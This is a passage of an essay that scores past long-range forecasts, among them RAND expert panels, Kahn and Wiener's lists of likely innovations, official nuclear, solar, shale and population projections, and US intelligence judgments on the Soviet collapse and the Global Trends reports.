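The experts' optimism is harder to explain away. Gordon and Helmer also asked the science, automation and space panels for the year by which they were 90% confident each event would happen. That year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the year by which they gave the event even odds. For an event given an even chance by 1984, twenty years ahead, the experts would typically have been 90% sure by 2000. Yet only a third of the forecasts had come true when Mullins's team checked, well after 2000.

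Events mostly happened within about a decade of the forecast date or did not happen at all. Among the 19, the latest happened ten years after its forecast date, and the outliers included just one later case, a communications forecast for 1984 that came true in 2009. So the experts were not simply a bit impatient. If they had been, many events would have happened fifteen or twenty years late, and the team would have had time to see them.

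We would expect this if the panels gave similar dates to two different sorts of problem. A driverless train needed money and engineering in 1964, but its parts were largely known. Translation with correct grammar looked like a similar step for a computer, and the panel gave it a range that began two years before the train's, although nobody then knew how to do it. An average over both sorts of problem gives a date that is too late for the first and much too early for the second. The opening question was about inventions the world urgently needed, on the grounds that necessity is the mother of invention. That cannot have helped, since the need for something is poor evidence that anyone can build it.

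The population panel erred in the other direction. The whole middle range of its answers lay below a trend line the organisers had drawn by continuing past growth. The panel's median gave 4.3 billion people in 1984 and 5.1 billion in 2000, against actual figures of about 4.8 and 6.1 billion. It put the population in 2100 at around 8 billion, which the world passed in 2022. The experts expected growth to slow, chiefly because of the spread of birth control, and it eventually did. But for the period they were asked about, their judgment made the forecast less accurate than the trend line.

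### The hundred "very likely" innovations

Kahn made his name at RAND as a theorist of nuclear war before he co-founded the Hudson Institute in 1961. In 1965 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences set up a commission on the year 2000 and asked him for a baseline of likely and possible developments. *The Year 2000* grew out of this work. Kahn and Wiener also published an article with almost the same title as the book in *Toward the Year 2000*, the summer 1967 issue of the Academy's journal, *Daedalus*.

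The book's first table lists one hundred innovations as very likely in the last third of the century. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, examined how confident Kahn and Wiener were in this list. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion that each item was very likely, and that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". This could mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to happen, or only that they thought 90 to 95 of them each had a good chance, perhaps 65 to 90%.

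Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because of the second table, which lists 25 items the authors called less likely. They described these as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which means odds between 5 to 1 against and 5 to 1 on, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If the second table goes up to 83%, everything in the first should be above that.

For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Richard Albright had eight technical experts rate each of the hundred forecasts on a five-point scale. A 1 ("Bingo") meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 ("Okay") a good one that had come true, and a 3 ("Not Yet") one that still might. A 4 was "Oops" and a 5 was "What?", short for "What were they thinking?" About 45 forecasts averaged 2 or lower, which counted as accurate.

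That cut-off is stricter than it looks. If seven judges said "Okay" and one said "Not Yet", the average was 2.125 and the forecast failed. It would have passed if one of the seven had said "Bingo" instead. Muehlhauser notes that averaging grades like these is a little dubious, though he doubts that it changed the results much. Vague wording in the forecasts also made the grades noisier. The judges largely agreed about direct satellite broadcasts to homes, but they differed widely on new techniques for keeping fit.

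Even with some allowance for this, Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. If they gave every item 92.5% and 45 happened, their average Brier score would be 0.47, against 0.25 for answering 50% throughout. Under the milder reading, with 75% for each item, the score would be 0.34. Muehlhauser cites research in which untrained people who were 90% sure of their answers to general knowledge questions were right 70 to 80% of the time. Kahn and Wiener did worse, though on a harder task.

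Albright's judges accepted about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication, and half or fewer in every other field. The four best-rated forecasts were cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and many uses of lasers. Of the four worst-rated, two concerned human hibernation, one the use of nuclear explosives for digging and mining, and one cheap ground-based missile defence.

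Albright asks whether Moore's law, the steady doubling of components on a chip, made computing easier to forecast than other fields. It probably did, but only for some forecasts. Cheaper, faster machines led fairly predictably to satellite television and office computers. The RAND panels also did reasonably well on data storage and legal search, but they failed on translation and the IQ test, where faster machines didn't help until someone worked out what to run on them.

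### The other thirty-five

The first item in Kahn and Wiener's second table was "true" artificial intelligence. By their own odds, it had somewhere between a 17% and an 83% chance of arriving by 2000, so they did not dismiss it. Elsewhere in the book, they thought it likely that computers would by then match or surpass some of the most human intellectual abilities. Strictly speaking, they dismissed only the ten radical possibilities in their third table, none of which they believed would occur by 2000, "or perhaps ever".

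Each of the 25 items counts as realized if what it describes was in use outside experiments by the end of the year in question. It counts as partly realized if a substantial piece was in use, or if the whole existed only in trials. For items that describe only a discovery, generally accepted evidence is enough.

| Item, in short | By 2000 | By 2026 | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "True" artificial intelligence | No | Yes | General-purpose models converse, write software and prove theorems |
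| Practical use of sustained fusion | No | No | No plant sells fusion energy |
| Artificially grown limbs and organs | Partly | Partly | Doctors use laboratory-grown skin, but nobody can grow a limb |
| Room-temperature superconductors | No | No | None works at ordinary pressure |
| Major use of rockets for commercial or private transport | No | Partly | Companies launch many satellites and few passengers |
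| Effective drugs for most mental illnesses | Partly | Partly | They help many patients and fail many others |
| Near-complete control of small changes in heredity | No | Partly | Doctors can edit genes in a patient's blood cells |
| Suspended animation for years | No | No | Embryos survive freezing, people do not |
| Materials near their theoretical strength | No | No | Graphene comes close, but only in tiny samples |
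| Mammals that breathe fluid | Partly | Partly | Animals and a few premature babies have, in experiments |
| Direct input into human memory | No | No | Nobody can write a chosen fact into a brain |
| Brain linked to a computer to raise mental capacity | No | Partly | Implants let paralysed people control computers, which restores an ability |
| Vigorous life of 100 to 150 years | No | No | The longest confirmed life is 122 years |
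| Chemical control of character or intelligence | No | No | Drugs shift mood and attention only |
| Automated highways | No | Partly | Some cars drive themselves on ordinary roads |
| Moving pavements for local transport | No | No | Rare outside airports and stations |
| Substantial crewed bases on the Moon or planets | No | No | None exists |
| Electricity below 0.3 mill per kilowatt-hour | No | No | About 0.3 US cents in today's money, far below usual prices |
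| Proof of extrasensory perception | No | No | No accepted experiment shows it |
| Planetary engineering | No | No | Nobody has tried |
| Modification of the solar system | No | No | NASA shifted the orbit of one small asteroid moon in 2022 |
| Conceiving and nurturing foetuses in the laboratory | Partly | Partly | The first baby from laboratory conception was born in 1978, but pregnancy still needs a womb |
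| A drug like soma in Huxley's *Brave New World* | No | No | No drug gives contentment on demand without serious costs |
| A technological equivalent of telepathy | No | Partly | Implants turn some patients' attempted speech into text |
| Some direct control of thought | No | Partly | Brain stimulation eases obsessive thoughts in some patients |

On a strict count, none of the 25 had happened by 2000 and one has happened by 2026. Including partial cases, the totals are 4 and 11. Several verdicts are debatable. Someone who considers laboratory conception the main part of its item could count that item as realized by 2000, and someone who thinks "true" intelligence requires consciousness could reject the one clear success.

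The authors also overestimated the chances of these less likely items. About four of the 25 should have happened by 2000 at the lowest odds they allowed, one in six for each item, and twelve or thirteen at even odds. The generous count just reaches four. If none happened, the chance of that result at one-in-six odds was about 1%, assuming the items were independent.

The ranking was much better than the odds. About 45% of the first table came true by 2000, at most 16% of the second, and none of the third. In shortened form, the ten items in the third table were:

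- life expectancy well beyond 150 years
- almost complete genetic control
- a modified human species
- antigravity
- interstellar travel
- electricity at a tenth of the price in the second table
- routine practical use of extrasensory perception
- artificial plants and animals made in the laboratory
- lifetime immunity to practically all diseases
- colonies on the Moon or planets

None of them had happened by 2000, and none has happened since. Artificial life has probably come closest. In 2010 researchers in the United States made a bacterium that ran on a genome they had built chemically, but a bacterium is much simpler than an animal, and they had put the genome into an existing cell.

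A score of zero out of ten is less informative than it sounds. Even if a quarter of such dismissals proved wrong in the long run, a list of ten would contain no errors about one time in eighteen. The ten items were also extreme by design, which made errors less likely. Five of them are harder versions of items in the second table, covering long life, heredity, cheap electricity, extrasensory perception and settlement beyond the Earth.

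## Official energy and population projections

Energy agencies and statistical offices take the latest figure for electricity use or population and carry it forward year by year, whereas RAND and the Hudson Institute drew up lists of inventions. The agencies' growth rates imply that a solar boom or a baby boom is unlikely, even if nobody writes that down. In Mullins's sample, 31% of energy forecasts and 41% of population forecasts came true on time, but these percentages can't show whether the failed forecasts were about the changes that mattered most.

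The table below compares some official projections with what happened. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts, roughly the capacity of one large nuclear reactor, and an exajoule is about 1% of annual US energy use.

| Quantity | Made in | Projection | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear capacity of the European Economic Community, 2000 | 1967 | 370 GW | 91 GW |
| US nuclear capacity, 2000 | 1974 | 850–1,400 GW | 98 GW |
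| World nuclear capacity, 2000 | 1975 | 3,600 GW | About 350 GW |
| US energy use, 2000 | Before the 1973 oil embargo | 201 exajoules | 103 exajoules |
| Wind and solar share of US electricity, 2020 | 2001 | 0.5% | 12% |
| World solar capacity, 2030 | 2009 | 244 GW | Passed in 2016 |
| US trade in liquefied natural gas, 2025 | 2005 | Imports of 6.4 trillion cubic feet | Exports of over 5 trillion cubic feet |
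| Growth in world coal demand, 2005 to 2030 | 2007 | 73% | Under 50% by 2024 |

### Nuclear power and the demand that never came

The forecast for the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union, almost certainly refers to nuclear power and should be scored that way, although Open Philanthropy's listing doesn't use the word "nuclear". The listing gives installed power in the EEC as growing a hundredfold, from a planned 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. According to Euratom's *Bulletin of the European Atomic Energy Community* (1967), the member countries planned about 4,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity for 1970. The 1970 figure is also too small to be total capacity, since Italy alone expected to use some 100 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 1968, about three times what 3,700 megawatts could generate in a year of running continuously.

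The US Energy Information Administration's *International Energy Outlook 2003* lists nuclear capacity by country. Its figures for 2000 add up to 90.6 GW for the six countries that made up the EEC in 1967, with 63 GW in France and none in Italy. Even with the countries that had joined by 2000, the total is only about 123 GW.

The forecast was not a wild guess, though. According to Euratom's *Seventh General Report on the Activities of the Community* (1964), electricity use in the six countries was 285 billion kilowatt-hours in 1960 and had been doubling every ten years. Euratom saw no sign of a slowdown and assumed that reactors would supply half of all electricity by the end of the century. Four doublings give about 4,560 billion kilowatt-hours in 2000, of which half is 2,280 billion. If reactors run 70% of the time, or 6,132 hours a year, then

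capacity needed = 2,280 billion kWh ÷ 6,132 hours ≈ 372 GW

Euratom's two assumptions lead to a figure close to 370 GW, though the forecaster of 1967 may have reached it another way. The assumption about nuclear power's share was fairly good, since reactors generated about 40% of the six countries' roughly 1,600 billion kilowatt-hours in 2000. But demand was only about a third of what the doubling rule implied, which explains a factor of nearly three in a total error of about four.

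France is the clearest case, because it did build its reactors. Global Chance, a French association of energy experts critical of nuclear policy, recalls that the report behind the country's big 1970s reactor programme forecast electricity demand of 750 billion kilowatt-hours in 2000. Actual demand was about 430 billion. Later reports in the same official series still projected 158 GW of nuclear capacity by 2000. France ended up with 63 GW, which supplied 76% of its electricity, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency. In Britain, where enthusiasm was weaker, a minister cited a maximum of about 40 GW for 2000, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1978). The country had 12.5 GW that year.

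Goodman and Krymm wrote *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000* after the price of crude oil had quadrupled in under three months, a shock that forecasters in 1967 could not be blamed for missing. Their projection of nuclear capacity was even higher than those from 1967. They reported that forecasters now agreed that "the days of cheap energy are gone forever". Fuel for a nuclear plant cost about a quarter as much per kilowatt-hour as fuel oil, and they argued that on economic grounds alone, nearly every new station meant to run round the clock in a large grid should be nuclear from 1980. After making some allowance for finance, safety and public opposition, they projected 3,600 GW of nuclear capacity worldwide in 2000, with a maximum of 5,300 GW.

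Goodman and Krymm knew that expensive oil would also affect electricity demand. But they had no evidence for estimating the effect, because economists had only measured how demand responds to small price changes. According to *What Can History Teach Us* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002), growth in American electricity use dropped to a few percent a year after the oil shocks, and reactors did not get cheaper, though their promoters had predicted they would. The oil shocks removed much of the need for nuclear power, which they had been expected to make indispensable. By the 1980s, American orders for new plants had vanished.

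World nuclear capacity grew from 16 GW in 1970 to 328 GW in 1990, but by only 21 GW over the next decade, according to Earth Policy Institute's *World Cumulative Installed Nuclear Electricity-Generating Capacity, 1970-2008* (2009). The same series suggests that Goodman and Krymm's forecast was too high even for the year they wrote it. They expected 92 GW by the end of 1975, but the series shows 71 GW.

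New information did not reliably improve these forecasts. Goodman and Krymm collected estimates, made over a dozen years, of what American nuclear capacity would be in 1980. The 1962 estimate was 40 GW. The estimate rose to 151 GW in 1971 and was back down to 102 GW by 1974. Actual capacity in 1980 was about 52 GW, so the oldest estimate was the closest. The 40 GW figure came from the Atomic Energy Commission, and Craig and colleagues describe a 1962 report by that agency as designed to sell reactors.

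The nuclear false alarm therefore resulted largely from a wider overestimate of energy use. For decades American energy use had grown in step with the economy, and the last official forecast before the 1973 embargo assumed that it would keep growing at 3.6% a year. This put energy use in 2000 at 201 exajoules, almost twice the actual 103. By 1975 one of the forecasters had lowered the figure to 172, correcting about 30% of the error. In 1979 two prominent economists, Hudson and Jorgenson, still projected 168, although they had guessed the energy prices of 2000 about right. Later researchers found that models of this kind gave the correct consumption only with prices several times higher than the real ones. They blamed the models' inability to represent technological change that arises within the economy, for example when high prices push firms to develop more efficient machines.

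Craig and colleagues compared actual energy consumption with dozens of 1970s forecasts collected in a government review and found that consumption was at the very bottom of the range. The review did not include a scenario by the physicist Amory Lovins, an advocate of energy efficiency, that allowed for such low use.

Past growth in demand showed no sign of the slowdown, but some official forecasters predicted it by looking at what people used electricity for. By the late 1970s, nearly every household in California's Sacramento valley had an air conditioner. Few households were left to buy their first one, so the state's energy commission concluded that growth in demand would slow, and it did.

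### Solar power, shale gas and coal

Solar power forecasts, by contrast, were too low year after year. In 2001 the EIA expected wind and solar together to supply a negligible share of American electricity in 2020. The actual share was 24 times larger, according to figures in CleanTechnica's *US EIA Projected the Future of Electricity Generation in 2001* (2022). The agency expected growth in renewables other than hydropower to come from burning biomass and household waste.

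The 2009 edition of the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* projected that solar capacity would reach 244 GW in 2030. The world reached that level fourteen years early and had around 2,000 GW by the end of 2024. Later editions started from a higher base, but for years their main scenarios still showed annual installations staying roughly level, while actual installations kept rising.

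One miss of this sort could be bad luck. A run of them in the same direction is harder to excuse. If a forecast F made in year t is the best estimate given what is known then, the revision a year later should average out at zero:

average of (F in year t+1 − F in year t) = 0

Revisions to a good forecast should not be predictable, because a forecaster who could predict one should already have made it. But official solar forecasts were repeatedly revised upward. IEEFA, a research institute that favours a faster move away from fossil fuels, noted that in one outlook the EIA raised its projection of American solar capacity in 2050 by about 40 GW in a single year, to more than 215 GW. Adding another rise of the usual size to the latest official figure would probably have given a more accurate forecast than the agencies' own.

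The EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) gives several reasons. Costs fell quickly, wind and solar plants produced more for their size, and some states required utilities to buy renewable power. Congress also extended tax credits for wind and solar several times, while the EIA's main projections always assumed that the credits would expire on the date in the law. Unlike the fall in panel costs, that assumption came from the agency's own rules.

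Policy alone doesn't explain the IEA's error either. Alongside its outlook scenarios, which follow current policies, the IEA publishes normative scenarios, which work back from a goal such as the Paris climate agreement. Pielke's *Hits and Misses* discusses a 2025 comparison of both kinds with what happened. Even the normative scenarios, which assume much stronger climate policy than governments adopted, had far fewer solar installations than were actually built. Nuclear power in the same scenarios has exceeded the actual level since 2010.

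Shale gas is natural gas locked in dense rock. Drillers release it by drilling sideways through the rock and cracking it with high-pressure water. American outlooks of the early 2000s treated shale as one of several minor sources of gas, and the boom did not appear in the outlooks until it had begun. The EIA's 2005 outlook projected that the country would import more and more liquefied gas, and companies built import terminals, some of which they later converted for export.

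The EIA now explains that from about 2008, longer horizontal wells, better fracturing and higher recovery rates lowered costs beyond anything in its model. The agency also publishes a high-supply case, which assumes larger resources and faster technical progress than the main projection, and in some years gas production exceeded that too. Average percentage error is a poor measure of forecast accuracy during such a change. The EIA notes that the percentage error for net imports increased significantly as they approached zero and then turned negative, since even a small gap is a large percentage of a number near zero.

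Before the shale boom, an EIA evaluation found that most of the agency's earlier outlooks had assumed much slower technical progress than occurred, and that estimates of gas resources had steadily risen. Shale was a much larger instance of the same bias. Missing it also caused errors in other parts of the outlook. Cheap gas undercut coal, so coal use fell faster than in most of the EIA's cases, and gas and coal prices were generally lower than projected.

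The IEA made the opposite mistake with coal. Pielke points out that its 2006 to 2008 outlooks projected a massive rise in power generation from coal. The 2007 edition projected that total coal demand would grow by 73% between 2005 and 2030. China was then building coal plants extraordinarily fast, and the forecasters assumed that something like that pace would continue. By 2010 the IEA had cut its coal projections substantially. Coal use has still grown since, so the IEA overestimated a real trend. The 1970s forecasts for nuclear power, and some recent hopes for green hydrogen and carbon capture, are closer to predictions of growth that never came.

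### Population totals and what they hide

In 1933 President Hoover's committee on social trends projected that the US population would probably reach 145 to 190 million during the twentieth century. It passed 190 million in about 1964 and was 281 million in 2000. Birth rates had been falling for more than a century, and the demographers assumed they would keep falling. Instead, the fertility rate (the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates) rose from a little over 2 in the mid-1930s to about 3.7 in 1957.

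The US fertility rate then fell faster than it had risen, to about 1.7 children per woman in 1976. In 1967, ten years into this fall, the Census Bureau published four projections of the country's population in 2000, ranging from 283 to 361 million. The lowest was almost exactly right, but only because two errors cancelled. The bureau assumed about 2.45 children per woman, far more than women went on to have, and about 400,000 immigrants a year, far fewer than came.

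Craig and colleagues found that an energy projection had also been right by luck. In 1963 the research institute Resources for the Future projected that American energy use would grow at a steady rate until 2000. Use grew faster than projected during the 1960s and then much more slowly after the embargo, so the projection for 1980 was about right even though the study projected no turning point. For 2000, the study's medium projection was 141 exajoules, but actual use was 103.

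The *Global 2000* report of 1980 forecast 6.35 billion people for 2000, and official bodies broadly agreed. In 1980 the IAEA forecast about 6.4 billion, although an IAEA article from around 1970 had given a more accurate figure of 6.1 billion. The table shows how the accuracy of the 1980 forecast depends on what is measured.

| Measure | *Global 2000* | Actual | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population in 2000 | 6.35 billion | About 6.15 billion | 3% |
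| Growth from 1975 to 2000 | 2.25 billion | About 2.05 billion | 10% |
| People added per year by 2000 | 100 million | About 80 million | 25% |

The projected total looks accurate partly because it started from the 4.1 billion people alive in 1975. Growth also depended largely on people already born, who included most of the parents of the next 25 years. An error in the birth rate therefore takes a long time to have much effect on the total. If the error in yearly growth rises evenly from zero to 20 million people over 25 years, the total is off by only 25 × 20 ÷ 2 = 250 million, close to the actual gap of about 200 million.

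The report projected that the population growth rate would ease only from 1.8% to 1.7% a year, but it had fallen to about 1.3% by 2000. A population doubles in 41 years at 1.7% and in 53 years at 1.3%. The report missed most of the worldwide fall in birth rates, the main change in world population at the time, yet its projected total was within 3% of the actual one.

South Korea's official projections missed a steep fall in fertility. In 2016 the national statistics office assumed that fertility, then about 1.2 children per woman, would recover to about 1.4 by the middle of the century. Its pessimistic variant assumed about 1.1. Fertility fell below 1 in 2018 and reached 0.72 in 2023. Annual births fell from about 438,000 in 2015 to 230,000 in 2023, yet the population was slightly larger in 2023 than in 2015.

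Demographers sometimes write the recovery into the model itself. For countries that have completed the long decline from large families, the United Nations has used a formula of roughly this kind:

next rate = m + r × (current rate − m)

Here m is a long-run level and r is a number between 0 and 1. If m is 1.4 and r is 0.9, a country with a fertility rate of 0.8 has an expected rate of 0.86 in the next period, and the expected rate keeps rising towards 1.4. However far fertility falls, the projection rises from the latest figure unless someone lowers m.

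In 2023 the Korean office stopped projecting a near-term recovery and forecast that the rate would fall further, to 0.68 in 2024. Fertility rose to 0.75 instead. It is too early to say whether this was the start of the recovery the office had long expected.

### Assumption drag

William Ascher's *Forecasting* (1978) reviewed fifty years of forecasts of population, energy, transport and other national trends. It concluded that accuracy depended more on a forecast's core assumptions than on its method, and it used the term "assumption drag" for forecasters' habit of keeping old core assumptions after events have overtaken them. Light's *Social Security and the Politics of Assumptions* (1985) listed assumption drag as one of four reasons why forecasts for the American pension system had gone wrong, along with the changing social and economic environment, technique and politics.

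Drag, or slowness to give up old assumptions, explains most of the errors above. According to Global Chance, French planners kept a huge reactor programme in their projections after the doubling rule for electricity had plainly failed. The Census Bureau's highest series of 1967 assumed women would have more than three children each, although the rate at the time was already near 2.6. The American energy forecasters responded to the embargo but gave up only part of the old growth rate.

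Extrapolating an old growth rate produces false alarms as readily as misses. A planner who assumes electricity demand will keep growing at its old rate predicts a fleet of reactors that nobody will need and misses the spread of efficient machines and buildings. Because both errors come from the same growth rate, a tally of forecasting errors would make official forecasters look too ready to believe in dramatic change if it included only the reactors, or blind to such change if it included only the efficiency.

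It is sensible for forecasters to be somewhat slow to revise their projections, because most surprising figures turn out to be temporary. After 1945, couples were having children they had put off during the Depression and the war, so it was reasonable to expect births to drop again. Demographers also had reason to expect very low fertility to rebound. When women start having children later, the rate falls for a while and then partly recovers, and it did recover in several European countries in the 2000s.

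A rough calculation gives an idea of how much delay we can defend. Suppose that a forecaster sees an odd figure and gives a 10% chance that it marks a lasting shift. If it does, the next year's figure will be odd too with a probability of 95%. If it is only a blip, the probability is 50%. Each further odd year then multiplies the odds on a lasting shift by 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9:

| Further odd years | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
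|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a lasting shift | 10% | 17% | 29% | 43% | 59% |

These numbers are invented, but with similar ones a forecaster should need about four years to change their view, moving part of the way each year. By that standard the partial revision of 1975 looks defensible, but the 1979 forecast of 168 exajoules and more than a decade of forecasts that solar installations would stay level do not.

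Forecasters also inherit assumptions from one another. The EIA takes its oil price paths and economic growth projections from outside sources, so outdated figures from those sources can end up in its own projections. Checking a model against history may not expose the problem. Ascher (2005), in *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making*, points out that modellers typically choose parameters from past patterns, so a good fit reveals little about whether those patterns will last. He adds that forecasts by different expert groups can agree without being reliable. In the 1970s, dozens of energy forecasts agreed with one another and were wrong.

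Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake of treating a few exceptional years as the new normal, as the IEA seems to have done with coal around 2007. An agency that corrected its lag by following the latest trend would make this mistake more often. More sophisticated methods were not an obvious solution either. Craig and colleagues mention a study of utilities' forecasts from 1972 to 1982 in which elaborate economic models did no better than extending the trend or using judgment.

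### The agencies' reply

The agencies object to this kind of scoring. The EIA says its projections "are not statements of what will happen" but of what could happen under given assumptions, chiefly that current laws stay unchanged and that policies with an end date expire on schedule. The IEA's outlook scenarios likewise follow existing policies. According to World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power*, comparing them with the net zero emissions scenario shows what further policies governments would need.

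A legislature that wants to know what a new law would achieve needs a baseline without that law, and a baseline that guessed at future laws would be useless for this purpose. Craig and colleagues would count a projection as a success if it proved wrong because people acted on it, and they think that energy forecasts, at their best, show people the consequences of doing nothing. Ascher (2005) adds that the policy conditions assumed in such projections rarely hold precisely, which means that few of the projections can be tested cleanly against what happened.

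Changes in law explain only some of the errors. They don't explain the rise in shale output beyond the EIA's high-supply case, or most of the fall in the price of solar panels. The Hoover committee's population range did not depend on legislation, and neither did the Korean rebound. Agencies also publish these numbers without probabilities, so nobody can tell whether the EIA thought 0.5% for wind and solar was its best guess or merely the result of its rules. Since the EIA did give a figure for wind and solar, but one close to zero, it is fairest to call them dismissed developments, whereas shale gas was an omission.

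When the rules do cause the error, readers can often tell its direction. The EIA acknowledges that its main projection typically overestimates energy use per unit of economic output, because new laws have generally reduced it, and that the assumption about tax credits led it to underestimate renewables. A reader who wanted a forecast could have adjusted for both. But the right adjustment can change, as it did in 2025, when Congress cut short the tax credits for wind and solar. A 2023 projection that let the credits run their full legal course therefore overstated that support.

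## US intelligence forecasts: the Soviet collapse and the Global Trends reports

Unlike energy agencies, analysts who forecast whether a state will survive have no curve to extend, so they have to rely on judgment. They have mostly judged that the state will last.

In November 1985 the American intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate, or joint written judgment, on domestic stresses in the Soviet Union. They found many, including slow growth, corruption and alcoholism, but judged that these problems would not challenge the Kremlin's control or threaten the economy with collapse over the next five years or for the foreseeable future. The Communist Party lost power in August 1991, and the Soviet Union dissolved that December.

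The five-year part of this judgment was correct, since the party still ruled in November 1990, but the open-ended part was wrong. The agencies gave no date or probability for it, but few readers in 1985 would have taken "the foreseeable future" to mean only six years.

### Decline reported, collapse dismissed

In November 1989, the month the Berlin Wall fell, US intelligence agencies expected the Soviet crisis to continue for two more years with Mikhail Gorbachev still in charge. John Helgerson, who ran the CIA's analysis, dissented in the estimate itself. He thought his colleagues were understating the likely change and saw a significant chance that Gorbachev would lose control of events.

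A year later the agencies took the unusual step of giving odds. For the next twelve months, they put the chance of a deterioration short of anarchy at close to even, and the chances of anarchy, military intervention and a real improvement at one in five or less each. By the summer of 1991 they thought that a revolution was under way and would probably remove the party from power within five years, but the party lost power within months.

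Even the odds that US intelligence gave in 1990 for the next twelve months are hard to score. Hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991 and failed, and republics declared independence one after another. A scorer could classify these events as anarchy, military intervention or a deterioration short of either. The Soviet Union dissolved a few weeks after the twelve months ended.

Some outsiders had predicted the Soviet collapse much earlier. In a 1969 essay, the dissident Andrei Amalrik asked whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984, and expected it to break up after a war with China. In 1976 the French demographer Emmanuel Todd forecast its fall, partly because infant mortality was rising. The historian Hélène Carrère d'Encausse argued in 1978 that the growing Muslim population of Central Asia would strain the empire. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a US senator, suggested in 1979 that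 the country could break apart along ethnic lines during the 1980s.

These forecasts correctly predicted a shift that most specialists did not expect, but their reasoning was weaker. There was no war with China, and the Central Asian republics were among the last to want to leave. People had also been predicting the fall of the Soviet regime since 1917, and most of those predictions are forgotten. Because these four forecasters were picked for being right, their success is weak evidence of how much weight such a prediction deserved in 1980.

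Moynihan later accused the CIA of missing the collapse and proposed abolishing the agency. Stansfield Turner, who directed it under President Carter, wrote in 1991 that nobody should gloss over the enormity of the failure. Critics also pointed to the CIA's estimate that the Soviet economy was somewhat more than half the size of the American one, while some émigré economists thought it was far smaller.

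The agency's defenders, including Douglas MacEachin, who had headed its Soviet office, responded with declassified papers. These showed that CIA economists had been reporting a slowdown since the 1970s, and that from 1989 other analysts there had written about instability and a possible coup. The agency had even been too pessimistic about oil. In 1977 it forecast that Soviet output would peak by the early 1980s and that the Soviet bloc would be importing oil by 1985, but the Soviet Union remained the world's largest producer.

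The agencies' critics and defenders both have a case because they are judging different forecasts. The CIA did report the Soviet decline, but until about 1989 the agencies dismissed the idea that it would bring down the system. The strongest papers the defenders cite date from the last two or three years before the collapse, when the evidence was in the newspapers, so they are weak examples of long-range forecasting.

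MacEachin himself gave the most telling evidence about why in December 1988, when he told senators that his office had never really studied the Soviet Union as a political system in which pressure for change might be building. He added that if such a study had existed, he could not have published it, and people would have called for his head. Absurdity bias usually describes an individual's own judgment, but here an official expected his readers to find a forecast absurd. Nobody wrote it as a result, so the record contains neither a correct forecast nor a reasoned dismissal of one.

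The agencies had already diagnosed this weakness. In 1958 an internal reviewer examined more than 80 estimates on the Soviet Union and found the great majority of their hundreds of judgments sound. He also found three serious errors, all political, including the failure to foresee the 1956 upheavals in Eastern Europe, and he blamed a reluctance to believe that the Soviet bloc could change. In 1983 the review panel that criticised the Iran estimates reached a similar conclusion about other surprises. *The Limits of Prediction* (Bobby W., 2019), an article in the CIA's own journal, reports that the panel traced the worst failures to forecasts of a single outcome and a "prejudice toward continuity". The estimate on Soviet stresses came two years later.

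We would expect people who always bet on continuity to make mostly sound judgments, with a few errors at the turning points. Bobby W. thinks that analysts do well when they extend the present, but that even the most experienced are "throwing darts" when they try to predict a break from the norm.

Other forecasters also assumed, without noticing, that existing states would last. Those in Mullins's sample who made forecasts about the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia for the year 2000 simply needed names for those places and had not dismissed the possibility of a breakup.

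### How the Council makes Global Trends

The National Intelligence Council (NIC), the small body that drafts the joint estimates, began publishing *Global Trends*, a series of long-range forecasts, in 1997. A new edition came out every four years or so and looked roughly fifteen to twenty years ahead. Unlike the estimates, these reports are public and rely little on secrets. Treverton (2021), who chaired the Council under President Obama, explains that secret information hardly helps with forecasts beyond a year or so. He was also glad that the reports were unclassified, because he thought officials would never have read a long secret document.

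The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2015* (2000) began with two workshops in the autumn of 1999, which identified the main forces of change and sketched alternative futures. The Council then held conferences with universities and think tanks on topics from migration to the arms industry, and settled on seven "drivers", such as population, technology and the role of the United States. Outside experts commented on a draft in October 2000, and the report appeared that December. Research for later editions was broader. For the 2017 report, Treverton's team consulted more than two thousand people and visited over thirty countries.

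The 2000 edition makes its claims with varying confidence. Most of the text states plainly what "will" happen. It also lists eight issues described as too tough to call, a page of eight "discontinuities" that would depart from the likely course, and four scenarios. It expresses fairly high confidence in its projections of population and resources, and calls the rest more speculative.

The first edition, *Global Trends 2010* (1997), did not try to forecast surprises, on the grounds that "genuine discontinuities" are rare, and focused on evolutionary change instead. This is reasonable as a statement about base rates, but it guaranteed that the report would miss any discontinuities that did occur. The National Intelligence Council circulated the study in February 1997 and reissued it to the public in November, saying that its judgments still stood. In between, Thailand's currency had collapsed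 and set off the Asian financial crisis, but the reissued text still had Southeast Asia among the fastest-growing regions in the world until 2010. The next edition acknowledged that the report had missed the crisis.

### Nine shifts in four editions

The end dates of four editions have now passed. The table below scores them on nine shifts. "Forecast" means the authors wrote that the shift would happen, at least in outline, and "possible" means they wrote that it might. "Before" means the shift had already happened or begun when the edition came out, and "after" means it came after the edition's end date. For scoring, populism starts in 2014, when anti-establishment parties came first in the European elections in Britain and France, war in Europe in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea, and AI in late 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

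| Shift | 1997, for 2010 | 2000, for 2015 | 2004, for 2020 | 2008, for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty terrorism | Dismissed: "no movement will emerge on a global scale" | Forecast: tactics "designed to achieve mass casualties" | Before | Before |
| 2008 financial crisis | Omitted: growth to come from "the integration of capital markets" | Possible: "The US economy suffers a sustained downturn" | Possible: "periodic financial or other crises" | Before |
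| China's rise | Forecast: "will preoccupy US policymakers" | Forecast: "increasingly capable regional military power" | Forecast: will "transform the geopolitical landscape" | Forecast: "poised to have more impact on the world" |
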